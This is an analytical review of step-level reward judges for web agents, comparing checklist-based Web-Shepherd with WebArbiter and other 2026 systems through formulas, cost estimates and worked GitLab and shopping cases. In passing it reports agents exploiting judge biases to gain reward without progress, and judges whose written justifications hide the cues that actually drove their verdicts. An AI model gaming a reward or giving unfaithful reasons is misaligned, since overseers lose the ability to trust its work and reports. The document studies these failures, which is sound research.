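The coarse items allow for a different order of actions, and Kim and colleagues explain that they are also meant to keep the judge from depending on one site. This is a good answer to part of the claim that checklists break when a page changes. "Narrow the results" names a result rather than a particular button, so it still applies if the shop moves its filters from the left of the page to the top. The checklist is fixed, but the judge reads the current accessibility tree at every step and can find the filters in their new place.

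A wrong item also leaves the ranking unchanged if the judge marks every candidate down equally for it. For example, if the shop has no delivery filter, no candidate can complete that part of item 2. But the item can distort the ranking if one candidate seems to pursue the impossible goal, such as by opening a menu to look for the filter, and gets an "In Progress" for it.

Valid shortcuts are harder to score. If the shop's search page lets the agent enter a delivery date and a maximum price at once, the best action may not follow the checklist's order. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes web agents that use generated subgoals both to plan and to earn rewards. The subgoals reliably indicated progress overall, but some successful attempts skipped one or more. A checklist judge may score such an attempt below a slower one that follows the list.

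Coarse items also leave many choices open. If two links might both lead to the kettles, the judge can't use item 1 to choose between them. The score then depends on how well the model predicts where each link goes.

Another advantage is that people can read the result. A developer who sees the score stall can check which item is stuck and read the feedback on it. The agent can use the same text. Kim and colleagues let the policy revise each action up to twice, showing it the feedback and the item labels but not the numerical score. The highest-scoring version became the final action.

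Explicit subgoals may also be harder to exploit during training. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), a paper on phone agents, uses verifiable milestones for this reason, warning that agents can learn to exploit a judge's biases and collect rewards without getting closer to the goal. A checklist's protection depends on how its items are checked. Web-Shepherd's labels are a language model's judgments, so an agent could still learn to write reasoning that earns a "Yes".

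The checklist takes little compute, since the model writes it once per task and it adds only a few lines to each prompt. Scoring takes more, because the judge writes five responses for each of five candidates, or 25 per step. Writing one response per candidate would cut this to five, but the 8B model's step accuracy would fall from 86.1% to 79.2%.

Kim and colleagues claim that Web-Shepherd is about ten times cheaper than GPT-4o-mini, which they price at $43.57 per 1,000 instances. That figure looks too high. They count an average of 81,287 input and 1,953 output tokens per instance, which would cost about $13.37 per 1,000 instances at OpenAI's 2025 list price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Web-Shepherd, at $4.67, would then be about three times cheaper. They use the same token counts for both models, so the saving comes from the small model, and a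 small judge without a checklist would be just as cheap per token.

### Checklists in later systems

*WebOperator*, from December 2025, uses Web-Shepherd's method but replaces its trained model with GPT-4o, which writes the checklist and scores the actions. When writing the checklist, GPT-4o receives the accessibility tree of the opening page, which gives it more information than Web-Shepherd has. At each later step, it also receives the labels it gave the checklist items one step earlier.

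In one example, the task is to set a GitLab status to "Resting due to leg injury". GPT-4o is prompted to assume that the user has already logged in and to leave out login steps, but the first item on its checklist is to log in. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking, because every candidate gets credit for the item.

*WebOperator* uses the score for more than Web-Shepherd's own search does. It keeps untried actions from several pages in one queue and compares their scores, which favors actions from late in the task, when the agent has already completed more checklist items. It also adds the scores of equivalent actions. In the paper's example, two equivalent actions that score 0.4 each beat a single action that scores 0.5. The ablation tests add components one at a time but never isolate the checklist, so its contribution to the results is unknown. The paper reprints the scoring formula with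 the same errors.

The agent in *Avenir-Web* (2026) writes a list of two to six outcomes from the task description alone. After each action, a model updates the status of exactly one of them. An item can fail or go back to "pending", so the list can record a setback, which Web-Shepherd's labels can't. The agent reads the list as a reminder of its progress, and the published prompts don't use it to score candidate actions.

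Outside the browser, some systems allow for errors in the checklist. In *Gecko* (2026), a judge checks an agent's tool calls (commands to other programs) item by item, but is instructed to "Judge correctness against policy, not checklist wording alone." In *Reward Engine* (2026), also about tool agents, three models draft criteria before any attempt and review them after the first few attempts, which show where acceptable solutions differ. If all three models miss a requirement, the review cannot detect the omission. On a live shopping site, those first attempts could also result in real purchases.

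*TRACE Bench* (2026), which tests how well models play a role in conversation, comes closer to rewriting the list during a task. The model that runs each test starts with a prebuilt checklist, updates the items as evidence comes in and occasionally adds a missing one. A web judge could use the same method to replace "filter by delivery date" after seeing that the shop has no such filter, but scores from before and after the change would no longer measure the same thing.

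Other systems wait until the attempt is over to choose their criteria. In *OS-Themis* (2026), one model reads the recorded attempt and picks out the steps that should have achieved something important, and another checks whether they did. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026) starts with no criteria. In later rounds it has a list of criteria with their statuses, and screenshots that a separate agent collected as evidence. *CM2* (2026) writes yes-or-no items from an existing record of tool use and judges them at each step. Criteria that come from a recorded attempt are less likely to assume a filter that doesn't exist, but they are written too late to prevent mistakes in that attempt, such as buying the wrong kettle.

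*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) combines general criteria for a category of tasks with a few specific to each task. Its judge for whole attempts reached 86.7% accuracy, and training with it raised an agent's success rate by 4.23 percentage points.

The judge in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses the task and the agent's latest actions, rather than a stored list, to infer what the agent was trying to achieve. It then compares screenshots from before and after to see whether the agent succeeded.

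## Judges that derive their criteria from the current page

WebArbiter writes new criteria at every step, after the policy has proposed its actions and before the agent executes one. Unlike Web-Shepherd, which writes its criteria before it has seen a page, it can base them on what the current page offers. It can also stop the agent from making a mistake, such as buying the wrong product, whereas judges that work from recorded attempts write their criteria too late to do so.

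### What WebArbiter reads and writes

The model receives the instruction, the accessibility tree, the earlier actions with the reasoning behind each, the starting and current URLs, and two candidate actions, each with the policy's stated reason. The model is prompted to treat the URL as a clue to the type of page, such as a product page or a cart.

Its answer has four parts. For the kettle order, with the agent on the search results page, it might look like this:

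- **State:** The page lists kettles. There are filters for "Delivery by Friday" and "Free delivery", and the agent has set neither.
- **Criteria:** Meets the Friday deadline (50%), moves towards a purchase (30%), avoids unnecessary steps (20%).
- **Analysis:** Ticking "Delivery by Friday" removes the kettles that would arrive too late. Ticking "Free delivery" may lower the cost but has no effect on the date.
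- **Answer:** Response 1.

Zhang and colleagues call the criteria "principles" and say the model derives them from the user's intent and the current state. But its input also includes both candidate actions, so it can choose criteria that suit the action it already favors, and it may use different criteria for another pair of actions on the same page.

The model writes the percentage weights, the analysis and the answer as one continuous text, and no program adds the weights up. In the four worked cases that Zhang and colleagues print, the weights sum to 90%, 100%, 100% and 110%. Web-Shepherd's score, by contrast, is an average over its checklist items, so a developer can calculate how much each item contributed.

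The printed criteria are also rather general. In all four cases, the criteria include some version of whether the action is correct and whether it moves towards the goal, and the remaining criteria are mostly about efficiency or the quality of the reasoning. These criteria would still apply after almost any redesign because they barely depend on the page. In these cases, WebArbiter adapts to the page mostly in its analysis. Four examples are too few to show that this is typical, but they raise the question of how much WebArbiter gains from writing new criteria each time.

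The prompt does not prevent the model from adding a requirement that the user never stated. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* guards against this by letting the model write zero, one or two task-specific items, each of which must be based on an explicit phrase or value in the instruction.

### Stage one: imitating o3

Zhang and colleagues found that a model prompted to judge without further training tends to give superficial and inconsistent reasons. They therefore had OpenAI's o3 write justifications for about 10,000 pairs and trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters to reproduce them, using next-token prediction as in Web-Shepherd's training.

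Every target text ends by choosing the labelled action, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they ensured this. If they gave o3 the label, its text was a justification of that label. If they did not, they presumably dropped the cases where o3 chose a different action, which would include some of the hardest pages and some with wrong labels.

### Stage two: reinforcement learning on the verdict

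Imitation also copies o3's biases, which is Zhang and colleagues' reason for a second stage. Here the model writes its own justifications for the remaining pairs and receives a reward *R* of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. Training maximises

average *R* − β × KL(current model ‖ first-stage model)

The KL divergence measures how far the current model's word probabilities have moved from those of the first-stage model. It is zero if the two are identical. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into odd or unreadable text that happens to end in the right answer. Its weight β is only 0.001.

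The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each pair of actions, the model writes a group of seven justifications, which differ because it samples its words at random. GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (*R* − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes the words of a justification more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far one round of updates can push the probability of any word. The table shows the advantages for a group of seven.

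| Correct verdicts out of 7 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | – |
| 6 | +0.41 | −2.45 |
| 4 | +0.87 | −1.15 |
| 1 | +2.45 | −0.41 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Pairs that the model always gets right or always gets wrong don't affect the reward part of the update. A verdict that is rare within its group has the largest effect. This helps when the model occasionally answers a hard question correctly, but does harm when the label is wrong. For example, if the annotator opened the "Kitchen" menu, the label may count a search for "kettle" as a mistake. If the model correctly prefers the search six times out of seven, the update most strongly reinforces the seventh justification, which prefers the menu.

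GRPO gives every word of a justification the same advantage. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise this in the training of agents, where useful and redundant steps receive the same signal. The criticism also applies to WebArbiter, which is meant to assign credit to single steps, because its own training applies one result to an entire justification.

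### What the reward leaves unchecked

The reward doesn't depend on whether the justification is true. If the judge falsely writes that the "Free delivery" box is disabled and then picks "Delivery by Friday", it gets +1, the same as it would with an accurate justification. The KL penalty doesn't help, because it compares the text with what the first-stage model would have written, not with the page.

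The reward also doesn't depend on whether the justification led to the verdict. A model can choose an answer because of a superficial cue and then write reasons that fit it. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, found many such cues in WebArbiter's training pairs. Only 24.19% of the pairs contain two actions of the same type that both target elements on the page. In the rest, the judge can often find the labelled answer by noticing that an element ID is missing or that one action is a click and the other a "fill". The stated reasons are another cue, because those for the expert's actions were written in hindsight.

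Zhang and colleagues describe the justifications as auditable. A reader can check whether the claims about the page are true and whether the analysis supports the answer, which is more than a bare score allows. But a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the judge would have chosen differently if its analysis had been different. One way to test this would be to change the criteria or the analysis before the model writes its verdict, and count how often the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues report no such test. In their ablations, judges trained without principles rank actions less accurately, which suggests that writing criteria helps on average, but not that a particular justification explains its verdict.

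### Choosing one action out of five

On live tasks, the policy proposes five actions per step, but WebArbiter can compare only two at a time. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a knockout tournament. The loser of each comparison drops out, so choosing one action takes four comparisons.

The next table compares how many judge responses different ways of choosing require. A round is a set of responses that the judge can produce in parallel.

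| Method | Responses for 5 candidates | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, each comparison once | 4 | 3 |
| Knockout, each comparison in both orders | 8 | 3 |
| Every pair once | 10 | 1 |
| Pointwise, one response per action | 5 | 1 |
| Pointwise, five responses per action (Web-Shepherd) | 25 | 1 |

A knockout needs *N* − 1 responses for *N* candidates, and pointwise scoring needs *N* × *K* for *K* responses per candidate. WebArbiter therefore needs about a sixth as many responses as Web-Shepherd. How much computing time this saves depends on the length of the responses, since WebArbiter's justifications can run to 4,096 tokens. Judging each pair several times makes WebArbiter more accurate, but each repetition adds four responses per step. On a fast connection, the user may notice the number of rounds more than the total number of responses, because each round must finish before the next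 can start.

A knockout is less strict than best-of-N accuracy, the main measure Zhang and colleagues use to rank judges. Suppose a judge prefers the correct action to any given rival 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. Best-of-N accuracy counts the judge as correct only if it prefers that action to all four rivals, which happens 66% of the time. In the draw above, the correct action needs three wins if it starts as A, B, C or D, and one if it is E. With a random draw, it wins the knockout about 76% of the time.

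Because WebArbiter writes new criteria for each comparison, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The winner then depends on how the candidates are paired. The tournament also picks a winner even when all five candidates are bad, and the verdict doesn't show that they are. With Web-Shepherd, the score can fall below that of the previous step and prompt the policy to revise its action.

### Five scores reduced to one number

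Miao and colleagues published their model, Similar, in March 2025, two months before Web-Shepherd. Similar reads screenshots, scores each step on five fixed dimensions, and combines the scores into one. It uses no checklist or written criteria.

The labels for the first three scores come from simulated continuations of the attempt, and GPT-4o supplies the other two.

- **Helpfulness** is the step's share of the progress still to be made. It is positive if at least one continuation succeeds and negative if none does.
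- **Odds of success** is the share of continuations that succeed.
- **Efficiency** is the reduction in the average number of steps left, divided by the number at the start.
- **Task relevance** is 1 if GPT-4o considers the step related to the instruction, and otherwise 0.
- **Coherence** is 1 if GPT-4o thinks the step follows sensibly from the previous one, and otherwise 0.

The formula for the helpfulness of step *i* is

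*H*ᵢ = (1 − *A*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *i* + 1) × (2*r*ᵢ − 1)

where *A*ᵢ₋₁ is the progress credited so far, *M* is the number of steps the task needs, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if any continuation succeeds and otherwise 0. Miao and colleagues print the last factor as (1 − 2*r*ᵢ), which would give every good step a negative value. In their own example, each step of a successful three-step attempt has a helpfulness of ⅓, which requires the version given here.

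Helpfulness is positive if even one continuation succeeds. If the agent wrongly ticks "Free delivery" and corrects the mistake in one of eight continuations, the tick still counts as helpful. The success rate would show the problem, since it would be only 1 in 8.

Training again has two stages. First, the model learns to predict the five scores, with the squared difference from the labels as the loss. Then Miao and colleagues freeze it and train a small gating network, which reads the prompt and assigns the five scores weights that sum to 1. The final reward is

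*R* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₅*s*₅

with *s* for the scores and *w* for the weights. The gating network learns from pairs of better and worse actions through the Bradley-Terry loss. Like WebArbiter's percentages, the weights change with the task, but here they do determine the result.

Because *R* is a single number, it doesn't show which scores produced it. Suppose all weights are equal, and two actions differ only in odds of success and efficiency. Opening the delivery filter scores 0.8 for odds of success and 0.1 for efficiency, while buying the first kettle on the list scores 0.2 and 0.7. Both get the same *R*, although the second might spend the user's money on the wrong kettle. None of the five scores measures whether the agent can undo an action, so no choice of weights would fully capture the difference.

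Zhang and colleagues object that scalar judges of this kind "collapse progress into coarse scores". This is a fair criticism of Similar's final reward, but Similar also predicts the five scores separately, and a developer could display them. The scores would show that an action is unlikely to succeed, but not why.

Miao and colleagues also tested which scores matter when the model guides a search. On their WebArena tasks, the success rate was 20.6% with the untrained backbone as judge, 21.0% with coherence alone, 26.1% with helpfulness alone, 35.9% with the three simulated scores and 38.2% with all five. Adding GPT-4o's two scores to the other three therefore raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points. If the test used the 30% of WebArena tasks that the team had set aside, that gain is about six tasks, too few to show that the two scores help.

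### Other step judges of 2026

Peng and colleagues kept WebArbiter's pairwise format but changed the training pairs. Their judge, SurfPRM, doesn't receive the policy's stated reasons, so it can't learn to recognise explanations written in hindsight. They also replaced the rejected actions. They used the human demonstrations to build a graph for each of the 50 sites, with the page elements as nodes. One kind of link connects an element to the one that contains it, and another connects elements that a person used one after the other.

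Six rules then pick wrong actions from elements that exist on the current page. Two of these rules produced 92% of the 9,821 pairs. The first picks an element with a similar label but no short connection in the graph, such as the 1984 film *Dune* when the task concerns the 2021 film. The second picks an element further from the last element the expert used. As a result, the two actions in a pair have the same type and both have a real target in 74.60% of the pairs, about three times the share in WebArbiter's data.

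These pairs are harder to judge by superficial cues, but the single-route problem remains. The graph has about 17 demonstrations per site, and if none of them uses the search box to reach the kettles, searching may look like a detour. Another rule, which produced only 3% of the pairs, rejects any action that the expert took a few steps later. In the kettle task, sorting by price before setting the delivery filter would count as a mistake, although the order makes no difference.

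Peng and colleagues try to remove valid alternatives by having a stronger model judge each pair five times. They drop a pair only if that model disagrees with the label every time, which happened in 179 of 10,000 cases. But if two actions are equally good and the model picks between them at random, it will disagree all five times for only one pair in 32 on average. The low number of dropped pairs is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

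Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, train a judge to write criteria for every step and score the step against them. They tested it on agents that answer questions by searching a set of passages, not on browsers. The model writes three criteria for an action, and a second output layer gives three scores between −1 and 1, whose mean is the step score. After a first stage of imitation, the judge continues to learn alongside the agent with the loss

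(sum of step scores − *R*)² + a penalty for drifting from the original wording

where *R* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a failed attempt, a good search might get 0.5 and a careless final answer −0.5. No one has to label single steps, but many other combinations also sum to zero. The loss alone can't tell which is right, so the judge depends on its first-stage training and on patterns across many attempts.

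ARCO's written criteria have the same weakness as WebArbiter's. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that only the imitation stage and the drift penalty control the wording of the criteria, because the signal from the scores does not reach it. The second layer also condenses the whole text into one vector before giving its three scores, so the design does not ensure that each score corresponds to the criterion in the same position.

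They did, however, test whether criteria need to change from step to step. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two facts, an agent trained with the full method answered 42.8% of 500 questions correctly, compared with 38.0% with three fixed criteria and 39.8% with no written criteria. With a second base model, the full method beat fixed criteria by only 1.4 points. These results modestly support changing the criteria at each step, but they may not carry over to web pages because search agents have only two kinds of action.

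Several other judges read screenshots. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a judge becomes less accurate as it receives more screenshots of an attempt, even when the decisive one is always included. Adding the same amount of random noise did not reduce accuracy, so the problem is distracting content rather than input length. Their nine-billion-parameter model therefore processes one or two images at a time. It first summarises every step in a few lines of text. Then it reads the summary, picks a screenshot and queries it with a specific question, repeating this up to eight times before assigning each step to one of nine classes.

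SeekJudge can look for evidence that an accessibility tree leaves out, but it judges steps only after the agent has taken them. On 278 tasks chosen for being hard to judge, it found only 33.1% of the steps that people had marked as wrong, and only 44.5% of the steps it flagged were wrong. When Wan and colleagues use it to train agents, their default is to add the average step score to the score for the whole attempt. Every step in an attempt then receives the same advantage, so the training does not credit individual steps.

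Shang and colleagues also wait until the attempt is over, but they take the subgoals from what the agent did. One model divides the attempt into groups of consecutive steps with a common purpose, such as "narrow the results", and other models score each step and each group. The reward for a step is its own score multiplied by its group's score. If an agent searches for "kettle" instead of opening the "Kitchen" menu, the search becomes a group, and the agent isn't penalized for skipping a menu step that a list written in advance might have required. As with SeekJudge, the drawback is that the agent may have bought the wrong kettle before the scoring starts.

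## What individual judgements reveal about each kind of judge

Zhang and colleagues support their criticism of checklists with two cases. In each, Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter judged the same two actions in a GitLab task, and only WebArbiter chose the better one. The paper also includes two cases in which WebArbiter chose the worse action. Kim and colleagues describe three common errors of Web-Shepherd. Most of these cases include enough of the judge's output to identify the cause of the mistake.

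### A milestone in the wrong menu

The first task is to create a milestone (a dated goal that groups related work) running from 15 to 30 March 2044. The agent is on the project's homepage, and the policy proposes two menu entries. "Issues" (`click [331]`) leads to the milestones, and "Project information" (`click [281]`) is a detour. Web-Shepherd labelled the two actions as follows:

| Checklist item | "Project information" | "Issues" |
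|---|---|---|
| 1. Navigate to Repository | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Locate Milestone Creation Option in Project Information | In Progress | No |
| 3. Set Milestone Dates | No | No |
| 4. Confirm Milestone Creation | No | No |
| Score | (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = **0.375** | (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = **0.25** |

These scores are approximate, because Web-Shepherd works with label probabilities and the paper prints only the labels.

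Only item 2 separates the two actions, and it places the option in the wrong menu. Web-Shepherd wrote the item before it had read any page of the site, so the location was a guess. It then relied on that guess when it scored "Issues", answering "No" on the grounds that the click would not reach the area "where milestone creation options are located". That label is correct for the item as worded, so the error arose when the model wrote the checklist.

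Kim and colleagues intended their items to be coarser than this. A coarse version would be "Locate the milestone creation option", without the menu. The new scores depend on what the judge believes about GitLab:

| The judge's belief | "Project information" | "Issues" |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones are under "Issues" | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Either menu might lead to them | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Milestones are under "Project information" | 0.375 | 0.25 |

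Rewording the checklist item therefore helps only if the judge does not repeat its wrong guess while scoring. It may well do so, because the same model writes the checklist and scores the actions. But it can at least read the page when it scores.

WebArbiter chose "Issues" because, according to its analysis, users create milestones in that section. Zhang and colleagues do not print the page's accessibility tree, so a reader can't tell whether this information came from the page or from WebArbiter's training.

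The paper presents the case as an example of several routes leading to the same function, with "Project information" as an alternative but unnecessary path. In its own analysis, however, WebArbiter judges that menu unlikely to reveal any milestone controls. If that is correct, "Project information" does not lead to the function, and the case is an example of a wrong location rather than multiple routes.

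### The wrong merge request

The second instruction is to "Go to the merge request on 404 link I have to review", check whether its author has responded, and reply accordingly. A merge request is a proposal to add changes to a project's code. The instruction contains no URL, and "404 link" reads more naturally as the topic of the merge request, though Zhang and colleagues take the instruction to refer to a URL.

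The agent is looking at a list of merge requests. One candidate action opens a request. The policy's stated reason is to click one "such as 'WIP - Post'", which suggests it picked the request more or less arbitrarily. The other candidate clicks the search box to look for the right request.

Web-Shepherd's checklist has five items: access the merge request's details, review its content, check for a response, send a reminder if there is none, and confirm completion. Opening "WIP - Post" gets "Yes" for the first two items and scores 0.4. The search gets "No" for all five and scores 0.

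The checklist items don't specify which merge request they refer to. The judge also gave the search no credit for partial progress, though finding the request is a necessary step towards opening it. And it marked the content review as complete when the agent had only proposed to open the page. The next table corrects these three errors one after another.

| Labels | Open "WIP - Post" | Search |
|---|---|---|
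| As printed | 0.4 | 0 |
| Search counts as "In Progress" for item 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Opening the page also counts only as "In Progress" for item 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Items 1 and 2 also specify the request about the 404 link | 0 | 0.1 |

Better labels narrow the gap, but the ranking changes only when the checklist items name the right object. Naming the right object requires no knowledge of GitLab, because the instruction describes it.

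The checklist has another gap that does not affect this step. The user wants the agent to write "Thank you" if the author has responded, but the list covers only the reminder. If the author did respond, the correct reply would match only the last item.

### Four causes of checklist failure

The GitLab cases show two separate causes of failure. Kim and colleagues report a third, in which a checklist sent the agent to a "Customer Reviews Section" and a "Product Page" that did not exist on the site. The fourth cause is a checklist item that accepts only one of several valid routes. Zhang and colleagues mention this problem, but neither of their cases clearly shows it, so the table uses the kettle task instead.

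| Cause | Example | Possible remedy | Can a redesign cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed location | Milestones in "Project Information" | Name the result instead of the menu | Yes, if a function moves |
| Invented feature | A reviews section that doesn't exist | Read the site before writing the list | Yes, if the site drops a feature |
| Only one route accepted | "Open the Kitchen category", when searching also works | Name the result instead of the route | Yes, if the site adds a route |
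| Wrong object accepted | Any merge request satisfies the item | Copy the object's description from the instruction | No |

A good checklist item therefore states exactly what the task requires without assuming much about the page. The milestone item was too specific about the page, while the merge request items were too vague about the task. An instruction to write coarser checklists would help with the milestone item but could make the merge request items worse.

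Kim and colleagues give no counts for Web-Shepherd's three most frequent errors. Besides invented features, they list wrong predictions about what an action will do. In their example, scrolling down would have revealed the "Save" button, but the judge gave it a low score and the agent clicked something else. This is the opposite of the preference for scrolling that the judge might learn from its training data, but a single case doesn't show which error is more common.

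The remaining source of error is misreading the current state. The judge overlooks what earlier actions have achieved, and the agent repeats them. A judge that writes its own criteria can also make wrong predictions or misread the state, because neither mistake requires a checklist.

### The charge of "template matching"

Zhang and colleagues write that checklist judges rely on "brittle template matching that fails under layout or semantic changes". Template matching normally means comparing an input with a stored pattern, such as fixed text or an element's position. In Web-Shepherd, a language model writes new checklist items for each task and interprets them on the current page, without stored patterns. The nearest thing to literal matching in the project is the element-ID rule that filtered the training data, and WebArbiter learned from the same data.

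The charge could still fairly describe the judge's behaviour. In the milestone case, the item contains the words "Project Information", and the judge gave credit to the menu entry with that name. It may have matched the words, or it may have interpreted the item's meaning and relied on it. Renaming the menu entry "Overview" and leaving everything else the same could show which. The entry should lose its credit if the judge only matches words, but keep it if the judge interprets the meaning, because an overview is a likely place for project information. Neither paper reports such a test.

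The second criticism in the same sentence of the abstract is that checklist judges often accept actions that only look correct. The merge request case is a clear example, but WebArbiter also makes this mistake.

### Where WebArbiter fails

In one of WebArbiter's two published failures, the task is "Check out my todos", and the two candidate actions are clicking the "To-Do List" entry at the top of the GitLab dashboard and hovering over it. WebArbiter chooses to hover, which does nothing on this page and wastes a step.

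Zhang and colleagues call this "safe-action bias" and blame the criterion with the largest weight, "Correctness & safety" (40%). The printed justification doesn't support this explanation. In it, the judge rates both actions "High" on that criterion and bases its verdict on task progress (30%) and efficiency (20%). Clicking is rated lower on both, supposedly because it may not show the to-dos and may cause unnecessary navigation. A general preference for safe actions could have influenced those ratings, but the text doesn't show whether it did.

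They also point out that the accessibility tree does not record what hovering does. That explains why the judge could not rule out a useful tooltip, but not why it doubted that a link named "To-Do List" would open the to-do list.

In the other failure, the user wants to set their GitLab status to "Enjoying life". One candidate action is `click [6780]`, and the policy's stated reason is that the "Set status" option will update the status. But "Set status" is element 6678. The other candidate opens "Edit profile", which is less direct, but its ID appears to be correct. WebArbiter selected the action with the wrong ID and described 6780 as "a clickable menu option". Zhang and colleagues do not say what, if anything, 6780 refers to.

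WebArbiter included the relevant check, "Correct element reference", among its criteria, but the result it reported contradicted the tree. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge accepted the policy's reason because it fitted the task so well. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) finds more generally that judges of web tasks tend to rely on an agent's stated reasoning more than on observable evidence. SurfPRM does not receive the policy's reasons, so they could not mislead it, but it would still have to look up the ID.

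Even if WebArbiter had detected the wrong ID, its weights might still have led it to prefer that action. They are 60% for task alignment, 25% for a correct action and 25% for a correct element reference, which add up to 110%. If the action with the wrong ID got full marks for alignment and none for the rest, while "Edit profile" got the reverse, the wrong ID would win by 60 to 50. A weighted sum allows a high alignment score to outweigh the fact that an action can't work. A simple program could avoid the problem by looking up each ID and showing the judge the element's name next to the action.

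These two failures resemble errors that Kim and colleagues found in Web-Shepherd. Choosing to hover is a wrong prediction about what an action will do, and accepting the wrong ID is a misreading of the page.

### How far the cases generalise

The cases prove that each kind of error can happen, but not how often, because Zhang and colleagues picked them as illustrations and do not describe how they searched for them. Authors explaining why their model is better will naturally choose steps on which it wins. To their credit, Zhang and colleagues also print WebArbiter's failures, but they do not show how Web-Shepherd judged those steps. Web-Shepherd might have done better with the to-do list. With a checklist item such as "Open the to-do list", it would probably have given the click a "Yes" and the hover at most an "In Progress".

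All four cases also come from GitLab, where many functions are several menus deep. On a site with one obvious route to each function, a checklist would have fewer chances to be wrong.

The site had not changed; Web-Shepherd's milestone item was wrong about GitLab's layout from the start. If a redesign moved milestones into "Project information", the item would become correct and the same judge would succeed. The case shows that a checklist can fail when it is based on a wrong guess about the page. It does not show that a redesign makes Web-Shepherd fail on a page it had judged correctly. Testing that would require judging the same task on both versions of the site.

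### What an auditor can check

With a checklist, an auditor can check whether the site has the features that the items mention before the agent acts. After each action, the auditor can compare the labels with the resulting page. The auditor can also recompute the score with a different label, as in the tables above, but this does not reveal why the judge chose the original one.

With WebArbiter, the auditor can check claims about the page, such as the one about element 6780, against the accessibility tree. But the justification gives no numerical scores for the criteria, so the auditor can't recompute the verdict. The missing scores matter more than the fact that the weights add up to 90% in the milestone case and 110% in the status case, because dividing each weight by the total corrects the sum and never changes which action wins.

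Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, propose a more systematic audit for judges that compare two chatbot answers. A model splits the justification into single claims and records which claims depend on which others. The audit then measures three things:

- **Soundness:** whether the evidence supports each claim and each conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion counts as no sounder than its weakest premise.
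- **Coverage:** whether the justification deals with the issues that matter. Another model lists these issues without seeing the justification.
- **Decision support:** whether the verified claims favour the chosen answer even on the least favourable reading.

Decision support is the lowest possible value of

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

where the weights *w* add up to 1. Each *d* compares the answers on one criterion, from −1 (the other answer is far better) to 1 (the chosen answer is far better). The verdict has support if the lowest value is above zero.

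For example, the weights for WebArbiter's milestone verdict, after division by 90%, are 28% for a correct element reference, 50% for goal alignment and 22% for efficiency. If the auditor finds that both IDs are valid (*d* = 0) and that "Issues" is ahead by 0.5 to 1 on goal alignment and by 0 to 0.5 on efficiency, the lowest value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the verdict has support. If the auditor can't confirm that "Issues" leads to the milestones, *d* for goal alignment could be anything from −1 to 1. The lowest value drops to −0.5, and the verdict has no support, even though it happens to be right.

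Sun and colleagues also use the audit for training. When two justifications reach the same correct verdict, the judge is trained to favour the better-supported one. WebArbiter's reward can't distinguish between them because it depends only on the verdict. An eight-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.1% on two benchmarks after this training, compared with 60.9% after training on verdicts alone. The benchmarks cover chat, code, mathematics and similar questions, so the gain may not carry over to web pages.

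### Whether the stated reasons drove the verdict

A justification can pass all of these checks and still not be the reason for the verdict. Researchers usually test for this by changing a detail that should not affect the verdict. If the verdict changes but the justification doesn't mention the detail, the justification is incomplete at best.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six models pairs of answers with invented labels, such as one dating an answer to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the answer with the newer date, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, again without a mention. Two other models mentioned the dates in about half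 of their explanations on factual questions, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found that judges rarely acknowledge such labels.

The models in these studies are old, and web judges do not see labels with dates. But WebArbiter's training pairs also contain superficial cues, such as missing element IDs and explanations written in hindsight. A judge could rely on these cues and still justify its choice by citing goal alignment and efficiency.

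Zhang and colleagues argue that explicit principles protect against this, and that a judge without them tends to "rationalize actions post hoc based on surface plausibility". Their ablations don't test this claim, because they measure only how accurately judges rank actions.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested the idea more directly and found that naming criteria can make judges favour padded text more. They asked five small open models to compare two summaries of equal content, then padded one with redundant text. The padding shifted 4 to 11% of the outcomes towards the longer summary when the judges only gave a verdict, and 9 to 14% when they first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, even though padding should count against a summary on conciseness.

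In a third procedure, the judge first collected quotations for each criterion without giving a verdict, then scored the summaries from those fixed notes alone. This nearly removed the effect, reducing the shift to between 0 and 2%. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and part of the improvement may come from the judges declaring more ties, which WebArbiter cannot do because it has to pick one of the two actions.

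Judges can also be tested on whether their stated reasons match the ones people would give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) split experts' explanations into separate points and counted how many of them a judge also raised. The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's match with the experts was almost 50% lower. In one example, which asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, o3-mini praised an answer for the heading "Under 100 Characters" instead of checking the length, much as WebArbiter accepted the policy's claim that 6780 was "Set status".

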